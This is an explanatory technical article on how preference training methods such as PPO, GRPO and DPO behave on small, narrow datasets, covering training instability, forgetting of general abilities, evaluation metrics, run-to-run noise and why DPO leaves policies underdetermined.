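# Stability and forgetting when language models are preference-trained on narrow datasets

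## How preference training works, and what "narrow", "unstable" and "forgetting" mean

Preference training adapts a language model using comparisons. People, or sometimes another model, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the better one more likely. Large developers do this on broad data to turn a raw text predictor into a general assistant. Smaller organisations repeat the step on the finished assistant with their own data. A clinic may have a few thousand patient messages, each with two possible replies and a physician's choice between them. A law firm may have the same for questions about tenancy law. Both start from an instruction-tuned model, which its developer has already trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and both want it to improve at their own work while keeping the general abilities they chose it for.

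*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) worked at this scale, adapting two open instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with fewer than 5,000 training examples per task. It used small datasets because a single hospital system cannot obtain the 30,000 or more examples that are common in published work. One task was to sort real messages from Stanford's outpatient clinics by urgency and by who should reply. Each of its 1,300 training examples paired a physician's decision, as the better answer, with the wrong decision, as the worse one. Scores rose on most of the clinical tasks. The study tested only clinical tasks, so it does not show whether the models kept other abilities, such as writing a letter in Spanish or following a request for a bulleted list.

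### From example answers to comparisons

The simplest way to adapt a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce them. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy, the model in training, gives to answer y after prompt x. SFT minimises

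−log π(y|x)

averaged over the examples. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable. It contains no information about what a bad answer looks like.

A preference pair does. It consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Such judgements are also often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. To turn them into something a computer can optimise, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

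P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the chance.

The assumption can fail when several people do the judging. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example with three judges, each of whom ranks three answers consistently. Their pooled votes form a cycle: two thirds prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. No set of scores for the three answers can reproduce this cycle. A clinic that pools the judgments of a few physicians with different habits may have some cycles like this in its data.

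A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training fits it to the pairs by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

which rewards it for putting the chosen answer well above the rejected one.

### Raising the reward while staying close to the start

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to write answers that score well. The standard objective, for prompts x from the training set, is to maximise

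average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually after SFT. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse to a handful of high-scoring replies. Over-optimisation occurs when a policy keeps raising a learned reward past the point where true quality starts to fall.

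KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The policy-first version, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers that the policy writes. The reference-first version, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is the average of log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)] over answers that the reference model writes. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy moves to 0.99 and 0.01. The policy-first divergence is then 0.64 and the reference-first divergence is 1.61. As the policy's probability for the second answer falls to zero, the policy-first divergence rises only to 0.69, while the reference-first divergence grows without limit. The objective uses the policy-first version, so the penalty is modest when the policy abandons an answer the reference model used to give, and large when the policy gives one that the reference model almost never gave. SFT instead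 amounts to minimising a divergence that puts the writer of the example answers first and the policy second. Many authors call the policy-first version "reverse" and the other "forward", but usage varies, so it is safer to go by the order of the two distributions.

The penalty protects only partly against forgetting, because it is averaged over prompts in the training set. For the clinic, those prompts are patient messages, so the penalty measures drift only on those. The policy could lose its ability to use French or do arithmetic without making the objective any worse.

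Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic way to pursue this objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is applied to language models, each token counts as one action.

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The program subtracts β times log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which builds the KL penalty into the score.
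3. A value function, a further network or output layer, predicts from the prompt and the tokens so far what the final score will be. The program compares these predictions with what actually happened and gives each token an advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse than expected that token made the answer. If the prediction stood at 1.0 before a token and 1.4 after it, the token gets a credit of about 0.4, plus a discounted share of the surprises that followed.
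4. The program changes the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit.

The limit in the last step is the clip. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and A its advantage. PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where the clip function cuts ρ off at the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a good token that had a probability of 0.10 earns nothing further once it reaches 0.12, and a bad one earns nothing further below 0.08. After several passes over the batch, the policy writes fresh answers and the cycle starts again. The clip and the KL penalty restrain different things. The clip compares the policy with itself a moment ago, so it limits a single round. β limits the total distance from the reference model, which many small permitted steps could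 otherwise make very large.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is close to PPO and uses the same clip, but it drops the value function. For each prompt the policy generates a group of answers, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The rewards come either from a reward model or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks the result.

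### DPO: the same objective as a loss on pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a reward model and without any sampling during training. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues is short. For a given reward r, define a policy

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt turns it into

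β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies coincide, so π\* is the best possible policy. Solving its definition for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training in the place of π\* leaves the DPO loss for one pair:

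−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]).

This is the reward-model loss again, with β times the log-ratio as an implicit reward.

For example, with β = 0.1, both answers in a preference pair might start with a log-probability of −20. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both probability ratios are one, the margin inside σ is zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training raises the chosen answer's log-probability to −18 and lowers the rejected answer's to −25, the log-ratios become +2 and −5. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7, and the loss is 0.403. This margin looks small, but the chosen answer is now about 7 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 1/150 as likely. The loss would also be 0.403 if the chosen answer had fallen to −22 and the rejected one to −29. This is a case of likelihood displacement, in which chosen answers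 lose probability while the loss improves.

If β were 0.5 for the same pair, the same movement would give a margin of 3.5 and a loss of 0.030, and further training on the pair would barely change the policy. At β = 0.1 the pair still has a substantial effect, so a low β lets the policy move further from the reference model before the loss flattens. The size of each pair's effect is proportional to σ(−margin), which at β = 0.1 falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.33 after the training described here. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get more weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Values of β do not carry over from one method to another. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for PPO.

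### Whose answers the policy learns from

On-policy answers come from the model in training, and off-policy answers come from anywhere else. The distinction cuts across the methods roughly as follows.

| Method | Learns from | Other models in use | Usual writer of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | None | People or another model |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Reference model | People, another model, or the reference model |
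| PPO | Prompts and rewards | Reference model, reward model, value function | The policy |
| GRPO | Prompts and rewards for groups of answers | Reference model, and a reward model or automatic check | The policy |

DPO data can start out close to on-policy. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference model writes both answers and people judge them, so at the first step the answers are the policy's own. As training changes the policy, they become less like what it would now write. But developers often use whatever pairs they have. For their summarisation task, Savage and colleagues took the chosen summaries from GPT-4 and the rejected ones from Llama 2, neither of which was the model being trained.

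Coverage is how fully a preference dataset represents the kinds of answer the policy could give. It matters because a reward, explicit or implicit, is a guess wherever the data have no examples. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, call narrow coverage the root cause of misspecified rewards, because a reward model may give high scores to answers unlike any in its training data. PPO at least generates such answers during training, so the KL penalty applies to them, whereas DPO never trains on them. According to the mathematical analysis in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), offline methods such as DPO need data that cover the whole range of possible answers, while online reinforcement learning can work with less coverage.

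A developer also has to decide how much of the model to train. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. The rank is the inner dimension that B and A share. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the total. LoRA saves memory, which makes it popular with small organisations. Karouzos and colleagues used it for all their training, on single graphics processors. LoRA also restricts the form of the change to the weights, but a small change to them can still change the model's behaviour a lot.

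### Narrow and small

A dataset is narrow if it stays within one field, task or kind of judgement, and small if it has few pairs. The two properties often occur together, and studies often treat them as one, but they cause problems in different ways.

*Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a small, narrow dataset with 1,918 questions on Australian law, each in two versions, for 3,836 training samples. *From Query to Counsel* (2026) describes a narrow but fairly large one, with more than 43,000 Chinese legal consultations. A legal professional approved each chosen answer, and each rejected answer is a fluent machine-written one with a planted fault, such as a wrong statute. A thousand pairs drawn at random from a general chat dataset would be small and broad. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained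 on mixtures that were neither small nor entirely narrow, with 126,000 preference examples, of which 40% were legal or medical.

A small dataset provides too little evidence, and more pairs of the same kind would help. At the batch size of 128 that Karouzos and colleagues used, one pass over the clinic's 1,300 messages gives ten updates, compared with about 336 for the Chinese consultations. The clinic will be tempted to train on the same pairs many times, and a few mislabelled ones can have a large effect.

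Adding more pairs of the same sort does not make a dataset less narrow. Forty thousand judgements about statutes contain no evidence on how the model should handle a recipe, a request in Turkish or a dangerous question, and training can still change the policy's weights in ways that affect all of these. A dataset can also be narrow in the criterion used to judge answers. The Chinese pairs all compare answers on legal soundness, so a model trained on them gets little guidance on tone or on when to ask the client for more facts. A large legal dataset can therefore provide evidence about the effects of narrowness, and a thousand general pairs can provide evidence about the effects of small size, but neither provides much evidence about the other effect.

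### Three things people mean by "unstable"

A training run can collapse if a bad update makes the policy write worse answers, and the policy then learns from those answers and does not recover. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of their algorithm, PPO, on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With neither clipping nor a KL penalty, it was −0.39, because training left the policy much worse than random on one task, which used a running robot called the half-cheetah. The networks were tiny and controlled robots, so these figures do not transfer to language models, but PPO for language models carries the same risk because it also learns from the policy's own recent outputs.

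Results can also vary between training runs. Chance affects the order of the examples, the starting values of any new weights and, in PPO, the answers that the policy samples. A random seed fixes these choices. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds may produce noticeably different models, and on a small dataset the spread may be as large as the gap between two methods that a study compares. Measuring this spread requires repeated training. Thede and colleagues evaluated every model three times with different seeds, which averages out noise in the test but does not show what a second training run would have produced.

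Finally, quality can peak and then decline while the training metric keeps improving. This problem is the hardest to notice because the loss curve looks healthy throughout. Rafailov and colleagues raised the possibility when they asked whether a late dip in performance under DPO was over-optimisation. Savage and colleagues took a common precaution. They trained for 1,000 steps, found the point where the error on held-out examples levelled off, and trained again up to that point. The precaution's reliability depends on the held-out examples, which usually come from the same narrow source as the training data.

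Authors can mean different problems by "unstable". Rafailov and colleagues call the older pipeline of reward model and reinforcement learning "complex and often unstable" and describe DPO as stable because it needs no sampling during training and little tuning of settings. Those reasons are relevant to whether training collapses, but they don't show how similar the results of separate DPO runs are or whether the quality they reach lasts.

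### What counts as forgetting

McCloskey and Cohen named catastrophic forgetting in 1989, after a small network that had learned 17 sums with the number one forgot all of them within 15 rounds of training on sums with the number two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts this experiment and attributes the forgetting to the network storing everything in one set of shared weights, which lets it generalise but also means that any change made for new material alters the old.

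Language models seldom lose an ability completely, so "catastrophic" forgetting has come to include partial losses. Thede and colleagues use the term when an ability falls more than 20% below the original model's level. They also argue that the usual test, a set of factual questions, misses most of what users would notice, and they sort abilities into groups worth distinguishing.

Knowledge and skill are what the model can do with the most effective prompt, such as recalling a fact, solving an equation or answering a question in Thai. Instruction-following is how reliably it does what the user asks, such as replying in exactly three sentences, producing valid output for another program or respecting a condition the user set two turns earlier. Default behaviour is what it does when nobody specifies, including how long its answers run, how much it hedges, whether it refuses a dangerous request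 and whether it attempts a vague one. A model can lose any of these and keep the others. Thede and colleagues report that, after training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on a standard instruction-following test, but its robustness across languages dropped by 16.4% and its answers became 4.3% less verbose.

The second of those last two changes may not be a loss, since a law firm that wanted brisker answers would call it a success. Thede and colleagues accept that some drift is a trade-off that depends on the application, so a measured difference from the original model is not necessarily forgetting. It counts as forgetting when it does harm where the developer wanted no change. In the Australian legal dataset, for example, half of the training samples pair a question with the wrong source document, and the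 chosen answer is "Given context is not sufficient to answer." A model that learns to say this about a missing statute is doing what it was trained to do. It would be forgetting if the model gave the same reply to someone who asked, with no document attached, how many grams there are in an ounce.

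## How instability and forgetting are measured

After training on a few thousand patient messages, a developer usually sees improvement on one metric, such as accuracy on held-out preference pairs. That metric can improve while the model's other abilities decline, so the developer needs several measurements to find out what else changed. These measurements also need statistical analysis, because many reported declines are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same training procedure.

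### Preference accuracy and reward margin

The easiest test to run uses preference pairs held out of training. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward margin for each pair, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs with a margin above zero, where a margin of exactly zero counts as half. By construction, the reference model has a margin of 0 on every pair and an accuracy of 50%. If accuracy rises on the training pairs but stops improving on the held-out pairs, the policy is memorising.

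The average margin and the accuracy can move in opposite directions. In one run, Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on a safety dataset, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. During the second stage, the model's average margin on helpfulness pairs rose from 0.62 to 1.23, while its accuracy on them fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. The average rose because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. Margins are also hard to compare across datasets. After one stage of harmlessness training, the average margin was 14.07 on the safety dataset and 0.93 on another, with the same β.

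Both metrics score fixed answers rather than text the policy generates, so a model that has begun to produce repetitive text may still rank two existing answers correctly. Both also depend only on the gap between the answers, so they miss likelihood displacement unless the developer logs the chosen answers' probability separately. They can also be a poor guide for choosing settings. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) tuned models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters and found that accuracy on validation pairs was always highest at the lowest β, 0.01, which restrains DPO least.

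### Win rate under a model judge

Win rate evaluates the answers the policy writes. A judge, usually a strong language model, compares each answer with another model's answer to the same prompt, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's answer. Win rate can reveal rambling, evasive or broken answers that the margin misses, but it also reflects the judge's preferences.

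In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured those biases in five models from 2024 and 2025, using pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. When the content was identical, four of the five judges favoured markdown over plain prose by 40 to 76 percentage points in their share of verdicts. The fifth, GPT-4o, favoured it by 10. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time on average. Preferences about length differed by judge: Llama 3.3 70B favoured padded answers by 44 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones by 12. The order of the answers had little effect. If a clinic's chosen replies are neatly formatted, DPO could raise the win rate by teaching the model only the formatting.

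Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels and with those of unrelated judges, and found this excess preference in most of the pairings it tested. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) points out that the raw rate at which a judge picks its own model's answers can't establish bias, because a model that writes strong answers should win often. Switching judges partway through a project also changes the measurement. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a different judge performed best on each of three datasets. A developer should therefore use the same judge throughout, choose one unrelated to the models under test, and report answer length beside the win rate. Even a fair win rate on patient messages doesn't measure forgetting.

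### Benchmark change and IFEval

Researchers usually measure forgetting by running general benchmarks on the original model and the trained one, then calculating the difference in scores. Shared benchmarks make this easy, but the difference can come from how the answers are scored. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with no additional training, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 62.9% when the scoring program looked for the right number anywhere in the answer, and 10.7% when it accepted only answers in a set format. Training that taught the model only the format could therefore look like a large gain in mathematics.

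Scores taken before preference training can be wrong in other ways. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tested a small Gemma 4 chat model on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, without the model's usual chat formatting. The model scored 29.0%, close to guessing. After further training on plain text it scored 52.8%, mostly because it could handle plain text normally again. *Style-Debiased DPO* discarded the 29.0% score and used 52.8% as the baseline for measuring the effect of preference training.

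Standard benchmarks mostly cover knowledge and reasoning. The most common test of instruction-following is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit, a banned word, valid JSON or an answer entirely in lower case. Because a program does the scoring, the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

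IFEval produces four scores. The prompt-level score counts a prompt as passed only if the answer follows every instruction in it, while the instruction-level score counts each instruction separately. Each has a strict and a loose version. The loose version also accepts an answer that passes once the program has removed markdown emphasis, the first line or the last line, so an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" need not cause a failure. It can also pass an answer that broke an instruction, for instance when removing a line brings an overlong answer under its word limit. In 2023, GPT-4's scores on the same set of answers ranged from 76.9% (prompt-level, strict) to 85.4% (instruction-level, loose). Some papers, including *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), report the average of all four scores, so IFEval figures from different papers may not be comparable.

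The program checks only form. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and a wrong name passes if the answer is short enough. Other tests cover some of what this check misses. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IFBench, which is harder and has 58 types of checkable constraint, and FollowBench, which covers style and content but relies on a model judge. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses instructions that go against a model's trained habits. This is relevant after narrow training because a legal model, for example, may add a citation even when the user asked for no citations. Thede and colleagues' CapTrack suite also measures default behaviour.

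IFEval's prompts are also single messages. Multi-turn tests check whether a model still follows a condition set earlier in the conversation, or can revise its last answer on request. A model trained only on single questions and answers could lose this ability with no change in its IFEval score. Models are hard to compare on these tests because each model's earlier replies shape what follows, so the conversations soon diverge. A developer can script the earlier replies so that every model gets the same conversation, but the test then misses errors that build on the model's own mistakes.

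### Distance, diversity and backward transfer

KL divergence can be estimated without an answer key, using answers sampled from one of the two models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measure the reference-first version on the new task's prompts and find that it predicts forgetting on other tasks. A sudden jump during training is a useful warning sign, but good changes can cause a large divergence as well as bad ones. Longer answers also tend to give larger values because the log-ratios are summed over tokens.

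A policy can also stay accurate while its answers to the same prompt become nearly identical. Tests that take one answer per prompt can't detect this. One way to measure diversity is to sample five answers to each prompt and calculate the share of their two-word sequences that are distinct. Five copies of one answer score at most 20%, and five answers with nothing in common can score 100%. Gibberish also scores well, so a diversity score means little without a measure of quality. For the clinic's urgency labels, lower diversity is the goal.

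Backward transfer summarises forgetting when training has several stages. Let R(j, i) be the score on task i after stage j, with T stages in all. Then

backward transfer = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ (R(T, i) − R(i, i)), summed over i = 1, …, T − 1.

Backward transfer is the average change in performance on earlier tasks between the end of each task's own training and the end of all training. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive value means later training helped. In one of Bhandari and colleagues' two-stage runs, accuracy on harmlessness pairs was 67.0% after harmlessness training and 61.4% after helpfulness training, a backward transfer of −5.6 points. In another, accuracy on instruction-following pairs rose from 85.1% to 87.8% after training on honesty, a backward transfer of +2.7 points.

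Backward transfer depends on the metric used to compute it. In the safety run where margin and accuracy diverged, it is −9.9 points by accuracy and +0.61 by margin. A method that learned nothing in the first stage has nothing to forget, so it can score zero and appear to have good retention. The formula covers only the tasks in the sequence, so a clinic that starts from someone else's finished model has to treat that model's general abilities as the earlier tasks. Backward transfer is then the average change in benchmark scores.

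### Why one checkpoint per method misleads

Comparing methods at a single checkpoint doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of how heavily the developer trained the model. Learning rate, β and the number of epochs all affect both how much a model learns and how much it forgets. Suppose method A reaches 75% on the new task and 60% on general tests, while method B reaches 68% and 65%. B may have forgotten less only because it trained more gently. If A scored 68% and 66% halfway through its run, A is the better method, and the developer should have stopped it earlier.

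Methods can be compared by plotting many checkpoints from each, with the new-task score on one axis and retained ability on the other. A checkpoint is on the Pareto frontier if no other checkpoint of the same method beats it on one axis without being worse on the other. One method is better than another where its frontier shows more retained ability at the same new-task score. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models per method under different settings to draw these frontiers for SFT and GRPO. Najafi and Fyshe similarly plotted win rate against average accuracy on ten benchmarks for DPO and two other preference methods, over five epochs and three values of β.

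Frontiers can hide instability because they include only each method's best results. A method that fails in half its runs can still have an excellent frontier, and a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky result. A fair comparison gives each method the same number of runs and repeats the frontier settings with new seeds.

### How much a two-point drop means

Suppose a model scores 80% on IFEval before training and 78% after. If the prompts are a random sample of possible prompts, the standard error of the first score is

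√(0.80 × 0.20 / 541) = 0.017, or 1.7 points.

The second score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of √(1.7² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points and a 95% interval from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 2.8. Because that interval includes zero, the drop of 11 prompts is only weak evidence of a real decline.

Both models answered the same prompts, however, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference prompt by prompt. Prompts that both models pass or both fail then add almost nothing to the error. If training made the model fail 13 prompts it used to pass and pass 2 it used to fail, the standard error is 0.7 points and the two-point drop is probably real. If those counts are 49 and 38, the net loss is the same, but the standard error is 1.7 points and the drop could easily be chance.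 The second case is more typical, since Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the error of a paired difference is usually about as large as the error of one model's score. A lightly trained model and its parent may agree more often than those pairs did.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces noise, because part of the noise comes from the model answering the same prompt differently each time. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per prompt cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half. It is also useful to test the unchanged model twice, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does, because any difference between the two results must be noise.

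### Run-to-run noise

None of this accounts for random variation in training itself. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got average scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This spread was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to interpret. The training was supervised and used 59,107 examples, so the dataset was narrow but not small.

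In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) give the most useful estimate for preference training. They used DPO and LoRA to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of about 60,000 pairs. They ran the training once with each of five seeds, then five more times with a single seed. Runs with the same seed still produce different models because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors. The table gives results in percentage points.

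| | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, five seeds | 3.9 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Standard deviation, five seeds | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation, one seed repeated | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Fixing the seed did not make DPO noticeably more repeatable. IFEval scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of 0.8 points on these benchmarks as significant. That threshold is reasonable for the mean of the four benchmarks but too lenient for IFEval alone.

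With reward models, by contrast, most of the variation did come from the seed. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models rank answers, the standard deviation of the mean score was 1.1 points across five seeds and 0.4 with one seed repeated. On the part that tests answers of similar quality, it was 7.2 points across seeds and 0.8 with a fixed one, so the mean score does not show much of the variation. *CaveBench* (2026) also found that the overall score understated the variation with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers individually marked good or bad. Two seeds differed by 2.5 points overall and by 6.5 on one class of question.

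These figures are probably lower bounds for a clinic with 1,300 pairs, since UltraFeedback is broad and large. Standard deviations in other DPO studies vary widely. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, and Li reports 2.3 points on GSM8K over five. Li also found that a software bug had kept the seed from reaching the data-shuffling code. Supposedly separate runs were therefore identical, so a standard deviation of exactly zero is a reason to check the code.

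Repeating training with several seeds is most useful when scores are compared within each seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) subtracted the SFT score from the DPO score within each of five seeds, which removes the random variation that the two stages share. Averaging five runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points reduces the standard error from training randomness to 0.5 points. It doesn't reduce the error from the choice of prompts, because all five runs are tested on the same 541. Five runs are also too few to rule out rare collapses like those researchers have seen in single seeds of online DPO. If one run in ten collapses, there is a 59% chance that a set of five will include no collapses.

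## Mathematical analysis: why few comparisons leave DPO underdetermined

Two training runs on the same preference pairs can end in different places partly because the pairs leave so much open. For a single pair, the DPO loss depends on one property of the policy, the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. If R is that ratio in the policy divided by the same ratio in the reference model, the loss is

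log(1 + R^(−β)).

Policies with the same R have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, which the reference model gives with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset has one pair for this prompt, with the first answer labeled as better than the second, and no judgment of the third.

| Policy | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Unseen answer | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | KL divergence from the reference |
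|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Near policy | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Far policy | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.9099 | 0.41 | 1.86 |

The near and far policies both make the chosen answer 900 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. Yet the far policy gives the unseen answer 91% of the time. Under the KL-penalised objective, the far policy is best if the unseen answer's reward should be 0.38 points above the chosen answer's, and the near policy is best if it should be 0.07 points below. The training pair provides no evidence about which reward is right.

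Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general version. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any policy made from it by multiplying the probabilities of a prompt's judged answers by a common factor and distributing the remaining probability among the unjudged answers in any way. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show a related weakness in the KL penalty. DPO is usually derived from a penalty over all possible answers, but a penalty over only the answers in the dataset leads to exactly the same loss. A low DPO loss therefore does not ensure that the policy has stayed near the reference model on answers outside the dataset.

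Better coverage removes some of this freedom. If the dataset also had a pair preferring the first answer to the third, the far policy would have a loss of 0.90 on it and the near policy 0.66. But a real prompt has a vast number of possible answers, and each comparison constrains only one ratio. Extra pairs help most when they include answers the policy has started to write, which is the argument for collecting judgements during training. A developer who sampled from the far policy would get the unseen answer almost at once.

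### Xu and colleagues' theorem

Xu and colleagues used this freedom to compare DPO with PPO. They considered the policies that result from fitting a reward model to the pairs as well as possible and then maximising the PPO objective exactly. According to their Theorem 4.1, all of these policies also minimise the DPO loss on the same pairs, but so do some policies that this PPO procedure cannot produce.

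The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. The best policy for a reward r is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), and that policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of r. Therefore, if r fits the pairs as well as possible, its policy does too.

Xu and colleagues use an example with three answers to show that a policy can minimise the DPO loss even though PPO can't produce it. The reference model gives the answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and in the only preference pair, the first answer is preferred to the second. If the policy gives the first two answers probabilities a and b, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is lowest when b is zero, for any positive a. A policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimises the loss. PPO can't produce this policy because it reweights the reference model's probabilities, which leaves the third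 answer at zero.

Language models give every possible token some probability, so they do not have such zeros. Once the third answer has a positive reference probability, however small, some reward function makes the lopsided policy optimal for PPO too, and that reward function fits the single pair as well as any other. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that the two methods share an optimal policy whenever a best-fitting reward exists. The methods still differ in degree. Suppose the reference model gives an absurd answer a probability of 10⁻³⁰. For PPO at β = 0.1 to make it as likely as an answer that started at 0.5, the reward model would have to score it about 6.8 points higher, which corresponds to being preferred in 99.9% of comparisons. The DPO loss does nothing comparable to prevent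 this shift.

The theorem also does not account for where training starts. DPO starts at the reference model and moves in small steps. In the example with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, suppose the policy has one adjustable score per answer and a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. Gradient descent then raises the chosen answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. When the loss reaches 0.41, the probabilities are 0.992, 0.001 and 0.007. The unseen answer has become less likely, and training has not come near the far policy, even though the loss does not rule it out.

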